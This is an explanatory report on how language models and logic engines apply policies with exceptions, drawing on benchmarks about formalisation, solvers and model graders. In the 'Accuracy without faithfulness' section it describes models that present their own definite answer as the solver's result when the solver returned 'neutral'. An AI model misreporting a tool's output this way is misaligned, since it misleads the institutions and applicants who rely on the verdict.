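Errors in the answer key also limit the scores. Three language models produced the key by voting on whether each rule was broken, and experts who checked a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. If 2% of the individual labels were wrong, a perfect model would match the complete list in only 56% of the second-level cases. Zhang and colleagues did not measure trained people's performance on the same task.

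The percentages also do not predict error rates in insurance or lending. Deciding whether a chatbot "suggested" something often requires interpretation, while the age of an assessment can be calculated from its date. Insurers and lenders usually need one verdict, and some errors do not change it. If a loan application breaks two rules and the model finds only one, the refusal is still correct, though the applicant may fix that problem and be refused again.

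The types of error carry over better to other policies. In more than half of the errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled on ordinary first-level rules, GPT-5.5 matched key words without checking whether the rule covered the situation. In one case, a rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that AI could qualify as a co-author. The chatbot had said that some people might argue for credit but that most guidelines rule it out, and GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation. In another, the rule banned "exact" deletion deadlines for biometric data, and GPT-5.5 applied it to the advice to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". A model that overlooks "exact" may well also overlook "completed" in a policy that requires six weeks of completed physiotherapy, and accept six weeks of missed appointments.

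The third level uses fictional terms, but it may still be relevant to real policies because institutions often give ordinary words their own meanings. NICE, for example, defines acute sciatica as lasting less than three months. At the second level, GPT-5.5 usually treated a conditional rule as only modifying another rule. At the third, it often listed the conditional rule as a separate violation, and these false alarms rose from 2% to 26% of cases. An institution whose policy has many definitions of its own should therefore not assume that a model will handle its rules as well as familiar ones.

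### Exceptions missed and exceptions invented

In the March spacecraft test, the models refused people whom an exemption should have helped. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5's most common error with exceptions was applying one whose condition was not met. For example, one exception covered users who asked exclusively about balancing religious freedom against child welfare, not about practical criteria for moderating content. The user asked about the balance in one message and for detailed criteria in the next, but GPT-5.5 considered only the first message and applied the exception.

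The form of the facts probably explains some of this contrast. A model is unlikely to treat an applicant as over 60 when a field gives his age as 25. But a conversation of a dozen exchanges contains many phrases that resemble an exception's trigger, and the policies at the second level average between five and six exceptions.

The question put to the model also matters. In the spacecraft test, a model that finds a failed requirement can answer "not eligible" immediately and miss the exemption. Zhang and colleagues asked for a list of violations, and exceptions in their policies often add duties that the chatbot can also violate, so searching for violations can lead a model to activate exceptions. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since the spacecraft prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, but neither study tested this directly.

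Smaller models also react to words that only look like a trigger. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a 2026 audit of compact decision models, added rules to the prompt that told a model to change its answer when a certain code word appeared. Models with at least three billion parameters followed these rules 85% to 96% of the time overall. But when the text contained a longer word such as "velvetwood" instead of the trigger "velvet", even the largest model was right in only 28% to 31% of cases, though it handled near-synonyms much better.

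An insurer could therefore see both errors from the same model. If the insurer supplies Maria's facts in four fields, the model is more likely to miss the exception for intolerance than to apply it wrongly. If the model reads the notes itself and finds that another patient "struggled with" her exercises, it may apply the exception although nobody judged her unable to continue. In *ContextAdapt*, both errors were rare, and missed exceptions were more common than wrongly applied ones. But which error is more common seems to depend on the task and the prompt at least as much as on the model.

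### Correct refusals on the wrong ground

A model can also misapply an exception and still reach the correct verdict. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that was late and outside the coverage, but had a valid waiver for the deadline. One answer rejects the claim because it was late, while another recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it was not covered. A test that checks only verdicts would mark both answers as correct.

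The first answer is a problem for the claimant, who will probably cite the waiver on appeal and then be refused again on a new ground. It should also concern the institution, because the same mistake will cause a wrongful denial when someone with a valid waiver makes a late claim that the policy covers.

Zhao and colleagues collected about 87,000 responses from six open models to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40% of the correct answers did not fully state the grounds for the decision, and this share ranged from 25% to 77% across models. The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one.

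Many of these answers may have been sound. To count as complete on the benchmark, an answer had to discuss every condition on the list, even if one condition was enough to decide the case. An answer that approved an injection because the patient had finished her physiotherapy would be incomplete if it did not also discuss the emergency list. The 40% therefore measures missing explanation, and the share of correct verdicts that rest on a mistake must be lower.

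Automatic checks were little help in finding the incomplete answers. The best of 18 existing evaluators scored 57% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task reached 69%. For now, an institution that wants to know whether its model refuses people on the right grounds needs a person to compare the stated grounds with the rule.

### Warning the model about exceptions

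Telling a model to look for missed exceptions can reduce wrongful denials but cause more wrongful approvals. Simpson and colleagues prompted Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. On the March spacecraft cases, wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and correct answers fell from 61 to 44. The model wrongly approved applicants with 499 hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants for orbital missions, for whom the statute cancels the age exemption.

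This trade would be especially bad for an insurer that lets the model approve clear cases and sends the rest to a clinician. The warning would reduce wrongful denials, which the clinician has a chance to correct before the patient hears about them, and add wrongful approvals, which go out without review.

Prompts may still help. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same warning, and Simpson and colleagues systematically tested just one such prompt. They also informally tried asking models to think step by step or to consider every exemption first, and noticed no real change, but they kept no systematic record. They have announced that they will compare three more approaches, which are giving worked examples, having the model criticise its own answer, and having it evaluate each route separately, but had not done so as of July 2026.

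Worked examples in a prompt can make a model less accurate. In a separate task, Simpson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a certain promise not to sue, using a standard prompt with a few solved examples. The model answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses, although "yes" was the correct answer for only about half. On a subset of 154 clauses, it was right 83 times with the examples and 143 times when the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and the question. Anyone who changes a prompt should therefore rerun all the old test cases, including those the model used to get right.

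### More reasoning and agent tools

Longer reasoning can make models worse at abstaining when facts are missing, but it seems to help them apply linked rules. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at the lowest reasoning level they tested and at its highest, using a looser score that also gives credit for nearly complete lists. The highest level made little difference for independent rules, but it added 5.5 points when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points in the invented frameworks.

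The 20 hard construction cases gave a similar result. With its default settings, GPT-5.4 answered all of them without extended reasoning and approved the £200 million claim that an earlier clause had excluded. At the "low" setting, it reasoned about every case and refused that claim. A difference of one case proves little, but a name such as "default" does not tell an institution whether the model reasons, so the record of what the institution tested should include the setting.

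Zhang and colleagues also tried agent software, which lets a model work through a task in several steps and check its intermediate results. On a sample of 900 cases, using Claude Code, a program meant mainly for software development, raised Opus 4.7's share of exactly correct lists from 33% to 41% at the second level and by one point or less at the first and third. GPT-5.4 gained six points at the second level and three at the third. These are useful gains from software that nobody had adapted to the task, but the models still produced a wrong list in most cases with linked rules.

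### Checking one rule at a time

An institution can also have the model judge one rule per call, as Erste Bank's prototype does. Whether this helps depends on what the model receives along with the rule. *AdaGuard* (2026), a system that checks content against several policies, uses explanations in which the model must judge each policy in isolation. This suits independent policies, where breaking any one is a violation. Under the injection rule, it would give the wrong result for Maria, because the physiotherapy requirement on its own gives "not met" and nothing would connect that result to the exception.

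In the one-at-a-time version of SafePyramid, the model judges one rule per call but also receives the related parts of the policy. The table shows the share of exactly correct lists for GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model that OpenAI made for checking content against a supplied policy.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
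| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

For linked rules, the method raised GPT-5.5's score by 16 points. The open model had been useless without the method, but with it outperformed GPT-5.5 given the whole policy. The method did not help GPT-5.5 with independent rules, which had no links to organise, or with the invented frameworks, which also required the model to learn new concepts.

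The method needs a separate model call for each rule, so a policy with 29 rules needs 29 calls. Somebody also has to work out beforehand which clauses belong together. In the benchmark, these links were known from how the policies were constructed, but an institution has to find them by reading its own guideline. The stored record for the injection rule would supply them, because it keeps the requirement, the exception and the emergency list together. If a link is missing from the record, checking one rule at a time makes the omission worse, because the model no longer sees the rest of the text and can't find the exception there.

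### What newer models have fixed

In these tests, the strongest models now rarely fail on a short chain of exceptions when the facts are clear. By April 2026, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 had perfect scores on the original spacecraft and construction cases, and Opus 4.6 made one error. The case of the 25-year-old pilot is therefore no longer evidence that leading models cannot follow an "unless" within an "unless". GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, still failed 9 of the 74 construction cases in April, and institutions that process large numbers of files have a financial reason to use such models.

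Models released later in 2026 still do poorly when a case combines many rules with facts in many places. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Grok-4.7, on 240 problems in taxation, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, games and the database program PostgreSQL. A typical problem involves about nine linked rules, and the facts are spread over spreadsheets, forms, logs and other files, which the model can search with ordinary computer tools.

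In one version of the test, the model received exactly the rules it needed, with all their exceptions and links, and human experts had checked these against the source. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average, 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 53% and the much older Gemini-2.5-Flash 35%, so models are improving, but on this evidence not fast enough for the problem to disappear soon. When GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the rules in the original documents, it averaged 55%. Supplying the rules therefore raised its average by only five points, though in procurement its score rose from 27% to 43%.

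The test does not separate applying rules from reading files, so some of these errors would not occur if an institution supplied clean facts. The differences between subjects are more informative. With the rules supplied, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86% on tax and 25% on PostgreSQL. The tax problems involve an average of 12 rules and the PostgreSQL problems 14, with chains of similar length, so the number of rules and links cannot explain most of the gap. Models may know American tax rules better from their training, or find tax records easier to read than database files. Either way, a good result on one set of rules is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, even if the two look equally complicated.

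## Running the rules in a logic engine

An institution can also have a language model translate the guideline into logic once, have experts check the translation, and then use a logic engine instead of the model to compute every verdict. Sergot and colleagues ran the British nationality statute in a logic engine in the 1980s, after translating, or *formalising*, it by hand. Much formalisation is still manual. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes formalising clinical rules as labour-intensive work for experts from several fields. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law and Order* that the American government's Direct File program for tax returns took more than two years and $16 million to build. For their own software, they had language models write more than 10,000 lines of executable tax rules from the official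 forms and instructions.

### From the injection rule to a verdict

The first step is to name the variables and describe what each one means.

| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes or no | The patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy for this complaint. Missed appointments do not count. |
| B | Yes or no | A clinician has judged the patient unable to tolerate physiotherapy. |
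| Assessment date | Date | The day of the most recent assessment of tolerance |
| Request date | Date | The day the insurer received the request |
| D | Yes or no | The patient has a condition on the emergency list. |

C is not on the list because the engine can work it out from the two dates. The descriptions need to be written carefully because a model will later use them to turn a patient's file into values. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for a similar product, calls these descriptions the most important factor in getting this translation right. If a variable counts months of employment, for example, the description should tell the model to convert "2 years" to 24.

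The second step is to write the formula: the patient is covered if and only if A or (B and not C) or D. Without "and only if", many engines could never prove that a patient is not covered, because the patient might still be covered in some way the formula doesn't mention.

The engine then receives Maria's facts, including the two dates, and calculates that C is false, so "B and not C" is true and Maria is covered. It can report that this part of the formula decided the case and print the policy paragraph it came from. If the assessment were a year older, the engine would return "not covered" and list the fact that ruled out each of the three routes.

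Many current engines use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test whether Maria must be covered, the solver adds the statement "Maria is not covered" to the rules and the facts. These statements cannot all be true, so she must be covered. If the assessment date were missing, either "covered" or "not covered" would fit the facts, and the verdict would be undetermined.

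### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a system that uses such a solver to check a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system. The software first turns the policy document into a *policy model*, a list of variables and logical rules. To do this, it splits the document into passages, has a language model translate each one into logic, and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can then read the rules in logic or in plain English, which the software produces from fixed templates. They can also run test questions and look at warnings about unused variables and contradictory rules.

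When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the assertions in the answer). The solver compares the translations and, by default, requires all three to agree. It then tests the claims against the policy model and returns a finding. The table illustrates the main findings using the injection rule.

| Finding | Meaning | Example of an answer |
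|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and the premises | She has completed six weeks of physiotherapy, so she is covered. |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | She has an emergency condition but is not covered. |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on a fact the answer leaves out | She cannot tolerate physiotherapy, so she is covered. |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | She completed all six weeks and stopped after two. |
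| Translation ambiguous | The models translated the text differently | She struggled with physiotherapy, so she is covered. |
| No translations | The text matches none of the variables | The clinic has step-free access. |

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, defined as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly confirms an answer as valid. Confirming an answer that wrongly refuses coverage lowers soundness as much as confirming one that wrongly grants it. The test set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 563 question-answer pairs about 59 documents. An and colleagues produced most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition. They ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and the system confirmed a wrong answer in ten of them.

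A checker that never confirmed anything would have a soundness of 100%, so soundness means little without the number of correct answers the checker confirms. Amazon's system confirmed 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Ten of its 179 confirmations were wrong, so a reviewer who accepts every answer marked "valid" would face an error rate of nearly 6% on this test, about ten times the rate implied by the soundness figure. An and colleagues chose soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request leads to a wrong confirmation.

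For comparison, a language model judged the same answers three times, and a verdict counted only if all three votes agreed. The model confirmed 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones, so 7.6% of its confirmations were wrong. So most of the logic-based system's advantage in soundness comes from confirming fewer answers.

The policy models in this test came straight from the software, without expert checking, which seems to help. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the policy model. Wrong confirmations then fell from two to none, and confirmations of correct answers rose from 11 of 44 to 20. However, only 18 of the 62 test answers were wrong, so the corrected system could still confirm up to about 15% of wrong answers. The people who corrected the model had also seen about two thirds of the tests.

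One error they corrected was a missed exception. The policy begins with the rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists special circumstances much later. The software had encoded that rule without exceptions. When a test answer granted a refund to a passenger the airline had refused to let board, the solver returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. This warning is useful, but it depends on the exception being somewhere in the policy model. If the software had dropped the exception entirely, the solver would have found no conflict and returned "invalid" for the correct answer.

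A finding also covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who wants to use a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may return the answer as valid and list the word "fake" separately as untranslated text. AWS's developer guide, *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, warns that with some ways of calling the service, the checks do not run unless the developer has marked the text to be checked, and the request still succeeds without an error message.

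### The Aethis engine

The engine that Simpson and colleagues sell decides the case itself. A language model drafts rules from the source text and cites the clause behind each one. The software compiles the stored rules into logic, and an SMT solver applies them to an applicant's facts in less than a millisecond. The result comes with the rules that produced it and quotations from the source. In the spacecraft statute, the 1,000-hour exemption is a separate branch of an "or". An applicant who satisfies that branch passes regardless of the others, so the engine cannot mistakenly tie the exemption to age.

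Simpson and colleagues guarantee that the engine executes the stored rules correctly, but not that the software retrieved all the relevant text or that the model translated it into the right rules. They call this translation the bottleneck. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases by subject experts that every new version of the rules must pass. They also have a language model score the drafts, but acknowledge that these scores do not measure whether the rules are correct.

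The engine scored perfectly on the paper's own 225 cases while running a reference version of the rules. This shows that the engine executes rules as intended, but it isn't evidence of how well a model formalises a new statute.

A test on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, is more informative because a model had to extract the facts from text. The engine gave the right answer in 900 of 949 cases. It made three errors in 99 cases where the rule combined several conditions, and 46 in 850 cases that mostly involved checking whether a text contained one particular thing. In these simpler cases, the verdict is essentially the model's own judgement, so the engine adds little.

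On one task, deciding whether evidence is hearsay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 77% of the time alone and 90% when it only extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. The stronger Opus 4.7 gained less, from 83% to 86%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the developers adjusted the system's hints while looking at the test cases. On six tasks chosen at random, the engine had no statistically significant advantage over either Claude model.

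### A misplaced bracket

With an engine, a misread exception becomes part of the program. Suppose the policy lists the exception for intolerance and the emergency override together and puts the one-year limit at the end of the list. The model that formalises it could easily apply the limit to both, so that C cancels D as well as B. The formula then becomes

A or ((B or D) and not C).

It differs from the correct formula in only two of the 16 possible combinations of facts.

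| A: six weeks completed | B: cannot tolerate it | C: assessment over a year old | D: emergency | Correct verdict | Engine's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | True | Covered | Not covered |
| False | False | True | True | Covered | Not covered |

Both errors are wrongful denials of emergency patients, who have the most to lose. The formula is right for everybody without an emergency condition, so it could run for months before an emergency patient with an old assessment applied. The engine would then refuse her and every patient like her, citing the assessment's age. If an emergency patient's assessment has no date, the engine returns "undetermined" and the insurer asks for a date that doesn't affect her case.

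*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies this type of translation error as "wrong scope". People make it too, and the classification draws partly on a study of 604,000 faulty translations by students.

The error is as consistent as the ones Opus 4.6 made in the March spacecraft test, but easier to fix. Moving one bracket will make every later verdict correct. The insurer can also run the old and new formulas on all its past cases and find exactly which patients it wrongly refused. With a language model, a new prompt might fix these cases and break others, as the warning about exceptions did.

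### How often models formalise rules wrongly

Tax forms are among the easiest texts to formalise, because they consist of numbered cells with instructions for filling in each one. Han and colleagues had several models turn American tax forms into programs and tested the programs on returns prepared by accountants. GPT-6's first program for 2024 computed every return correctly, and its first program for 2025 got 95% right. Claude Opus 5.5's first programs scored 92% for 2024 and 53% for 2025.

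The software then compared each program's results with a separate set of worked returns and had the model rewrite any cell that didn't match. This brought GPT-6's 2025 program to 100%. When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, it got only 66% right, even with web search. Judging by the percentages, the two tests seem to have used slightly different sets of returns, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

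An error in a single line can make many tax returns wrong. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 computed 91% of cells correctly but only 35% of returns, mainly because of an error in the line for the tax refund. That error made every return with a refund wrong but didn't affect the others.

Han and colleagues also took 50 cells that Opus 5.5 had written and used software to compare each with a reference version. The software proved mathematically that the two versions always agree for 43 cells, and found inputs on which they differ for the other seven. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of those seven. In the other, the reference gave widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 that the instructions specify. An institution that checks a model's formalisation against an older, handmade one should not assume that the older one is right.

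Even a perfect score on real returns leaves some of the program untested. The test returns for 2024 used 99% of the cells but only 73% of the branches, the paths a program takes depending on whether a condition is true or false. An exception that few people need is likely to be on one of the untested branches.

Clinical guidelines are harder to formalise. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 formalise NICE's guidance on diagnosing two cancers. Three clinicians judged about 55% of the lung cancer rules completely correct. The most common fault was that an otherwise plausible rule left out a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also failed to represent the order in a recommendation to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. All the rules ran without errors, so running them did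 not reveal which ones were incomplete.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, also seems to have had trouble. For *MedGuideX* (2026), it turned 3,796 clinical recommendations into decision trees, checked whether the trees were complete and supported by the guideline, and rejected about a quarter of them. These figures involve no human review, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) looks for errors in formalised rules without a reference version. A model formalises a rule, translates the result back into English, and formalises that English again. If the two formal versions are not equivalent, some step has changed the meaning. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent versions for 45% to 67% of the rules. These figures don't give the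 error rate of the first formalisation, because a later step may have introduced the error.

Targeted repairs raised agreement to between 79% and 95%. In the rules that no repair method fixed, recurring problems included exceptions, whose meaning was reversed in the translation back to English, and nested conditions where the two versions arranged "and" and "or" differently. The misread injection formula is an error of the second kind.

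Agreement between the two versions doesn't prove that the first was right. If the first version drops the one-year limit, its English translation will lack the limit too, and the second version will match the first. A separate language comparison flagged drift from the original in about 16% of the rules that had passed, though Amrollahi and colleagues warn that this comparison is unreliable on legal text.

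Several smaller studies describe the same difficulties. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which covers traffic rules, found that the model captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently establish which rule prevails when two conflict, which an override such as D depends on. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three translations contained errors that were noticed only while the paper was being written. One of the three was a check that every case would have passed. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) notes that most automated methods test whether the logic is consistent and runs, but rarely whether an exception applies too broadly.

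### Accuracy without faithfulness

A model can also produce a formalisation and then ignore it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) tested five models on 610 examples based on real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the model has to decide whether the clause guarantees the statement, rules it out or does neither ("neutral").

The study compared three ways of using a model. The model could answer directly, formalise the text and then classify the example as if running the logic, or formalise the text and leave the classification to an SMT solver.

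| Model | Direct answer | Model works from the logic | Solver runs the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model scored higher when it answered from the logic it had written than when a solver ran that logic. Both methods used the same formalisation, so the extra correct answers cannot have followed from it. Wang and colleagues call one form of this *scope laundering*, in which the model gives a definite answer as the solver's when the solver actually returns "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate drops to 28.6% when cases with invalid code are excluded.

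The solver scored low because the formalisations were poor. The share of code that still failed after three rounds of repair ranged from 0% for Claude to 29% for Llama. Other formalisations contained invented premises. For example, one model was given a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request, and it derived permissions and obligations that the text doesn't mention.

The labels are also unusually strict. Wang and colleagues changed 109 of the original labels, 89 of them from a definite answer to "neutral". One clause, for example, covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would surely take this to include spoken information, but the strict label is "neutral" because the clause doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples, and stronger models than these five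 are now available. Still, an insurer that asks a model to "apply the formula" and report the result can't be sure that the formula affected it, so the verdict has to come from the engine's own output.

### Whether an engine is worth the trouble

The main advantage of a logic engine is that its verdicts change only when someone changes the rules or the facts. AWS, for example, lets an institution lock each version of its policy model and use it while staff edit the next one. The institution can therefore be sure it is running the rules it tested. If it used a language model that the supplier updates without notice, it couldn't assume the model still behaved as it did in testing.

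An engine's record of a decision is also better evidence than a model's explanation, because it shows which conditions the engine evaluated and which one decided the case. If the stored rules are wrong, the record can still show the wrong factor, but an applicant's lawyer can find the mistake by comparing them with the published policy.

The most serious objection is that many guidelines are too imprecise to formalise. *PathWISE* (2026), a system that converts flowcharts for cancer referrals into code, first marks every step that it cannot express without making an assumption, often because a term is subjective or a threshold is missing. Filling such a gap with a number changes the guideline, and a standard such as "good character" still needs a person's judgement.

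Each new edition of a guideline also requires a fresh formalisation or careful changes to the old one, followed by another expert check and a rerun of every test. The experts have a lot to read when the guideline is long. Amazon's software, for example, turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An and colleagues also list tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions as hard to formalise without human help. Amrollahi and colleagues formalised each rule separately and suggest giving closely linked rules to the model together.

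Finally, a language model usually still reads the case file. When Gupta and colleagues ran their pancreatic cancer rules on 20 invented patients, the system produced on average 77% of the recommendations it should have, and 89% of those it produced were right. They attribute most of the errors to missing or superfluous patient facts, not to the rules. Their engine also treats any fact the file doesn't mention as false, which is unsafe for real records with gaps. *DeonticBench* (2026) is a set of 6,232 tasks on taxes, baggage fees, immigration and housing. Models can write programs for a solver to complete the tasks, but they still perform poorly on the harder parts.

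How much an engine adds therefore depends on the guideline. Leading models already apply short, clear rules like the injection rule almost without error, so a small insurer with a few such rules may gain little accuracy by formalising them, though it would still gain a stable record. An engine is much easier to justify for something like the tax code, where dozens of definite rules depend on each other, the text changes once a year, and one expert check covers millions of returns.

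### Mixed designs

Most guidelines contain both definite rules and judgements, so an institution can divide the work. The engine handles dates, thresholds and how conditions combine. A person, or a model for minor matters, decides the conditions that need judgement, and each decision enters the formula as a fact with a name and a date attached. B already works like this, and the hospital system in Bonn is a simple version of the design.

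Wang and colleagues propose a way to save lawyers' time. When the solver returns "neutral", it can look for the smallest set of assumptions that would produce a definite answer. The lawyer then only has to decide whether those assumptions are justified, for instance whether speech counts as a form of disclosure.

An institution can also run the engine alongside a model that reads the original guideline, and send every disagreement to a person. With the misread injection formula, the engine would refuse the emergency patient, while a good model reading the policy would probably approve her. The model has to read the policy itself, because a model that sees only the stored formula would repeat the formula's error.

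When the solver marks an answer "invalid", AWS recommends that the software show the chatbot the rules it contradicted and have it rewrite the answer. If the policy model contained the misread formula, a chatbot that had correctly told an emergency patient she was covered would be given the faulty rule and told to comply with it. The chatbot would then tell her she was not covered, and the solver would confirm that answer as valid.

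## Measuring errors that do not announce themselves

A model that overlooks an exception produces verdicts that look normal, and so does a logic engine with a misplaced bracket. An institution can find these errors only by comparing the verdicts with answers it already trusts, and only if its test includes cases where the errors would change the verdict.

### Agreeing on the right answer

The *reference verdict* is the answer that a test treats as correct. One careful person could set it for a tidy file and the injection rule, but with real files, two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether "struggled with the exercises" means that a patient cannot tolerate physiotherapy.

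At least two experts should therefore decide each case without seeing each other's answers or the model's. An expert who has seen the model's answer may lean towards it, so the test would partly compare the model with itself. The experts should also record which clause decided the case, because two people can agree on "not covered" for different reasons.

Percentage agreement can mislead when most cases have the same outcome. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of requests and agree on 95% of them. If each had approved 95% of requests at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of the requests that at least one of these reviewers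 would refuse, they agree on only a third. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for larger panels and graded scores.

Low agreement often comes from a few questions that the rules leave open. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions but −0.34 on the five answers to the third, which depended on an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the exception. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the other gave 1 or 2, because the official grading rules don't specify how serious this omission is. Five answers are very few, but disagreement over how heavily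 to penalise a correct verdict on incomplete grounds is familiar.

After the independent round, a third expert or a panel settles the disagreements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) separates disagreements caused by a reviewer's mistake, ambiguous evidence, unclear labelling instructions, or a source document that contradicts itself. If a reviewer made a mistake, the panel can find the right answer. If the evidence is ambiguous and the ambiguity can't be resolved, Lonkar recommends labelling the case as ambiguous or listing the acceptable answers, and keeping the original labels on record.

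A test of guideline decisions therefore needs a class for cases with no settled answer. This class differs from "undetermined", which experts use when they agree that a decisive fact is missing. A model should usually pass an unsettled case to a person, and testers can count how often it does. If the guideline is ambiguous, someone with authority over it should choose a reading, which gives the case an answer.

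Experts can identify unsettled cases by marking every verdict they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using models that rated online comments for toxicity. When each rater had to choose one answer, as is usual, the researchers selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

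A team can also misuse the class of unsettled cases. Exceptions cause many of the disputes, so dropping every disputed case from the test will probably raise the model's score by removing the cases the team most needed to examine. The team should report how many cases it classed as unsettled and which rules they involve.

### Using a model as the grader

Expert time is expensive, so many studies have a language model grade the answers. An ordinary program can grade verdicts from a fixed list, such as "covered" and "not covered", by comparing them with the reference. A model is therefore useful mainly for grading written reasons, but the ready-made evaluators in RGDT-Bench did little better than guessing when they had to spot incomplete grounds.

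A model that grades without a reference verdict tends to accept the errors it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because the grader and the graded model agreed on wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, describes the same risk when the two models are from the same family. If both models overlook the exception for intolerance, the grader will mark the refusal of Maria's injection as correct.

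Adding more graders helps less than it seems to, because graders tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested graders that picked the better of two responses. Ten graders built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the standard formula, n graders whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent graders, which gives about 3.5 for these ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. With a correlation of 0.56, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

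Models can also agree with each other on questions that divide experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the same Thai exam answers. On the disputed answers, 22 gave scores in or near the lenient examiners' range, and none matched the strict examiner. An institution might want strict grading to check whether its system identified the exception, but none of these models would grade that way by default.

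Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, suggest calling in a person when model graders disagree about a critical case. That is sensible, but graders often err together, so their agreement is weak evidence that a case is fine. Clegg and colleagues also point out that omissions can currently be checked only by comparing the output with the source by hand.

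Model graders are more accurate when they are given the correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, the grader had the official answer and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's responses. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all responses and wrongly passed only 0.9%. An institution could use such a grader to screen responses, with a person reading everything it fails and a sample of what it passes.

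The institution should validate the grader on the kind of text it will grade. *BenGER* (2026), which covers German legal problems, found that a model grader's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. In a formal test of whether a model could stand in for a human reviewer, which used an expert's grades as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models.

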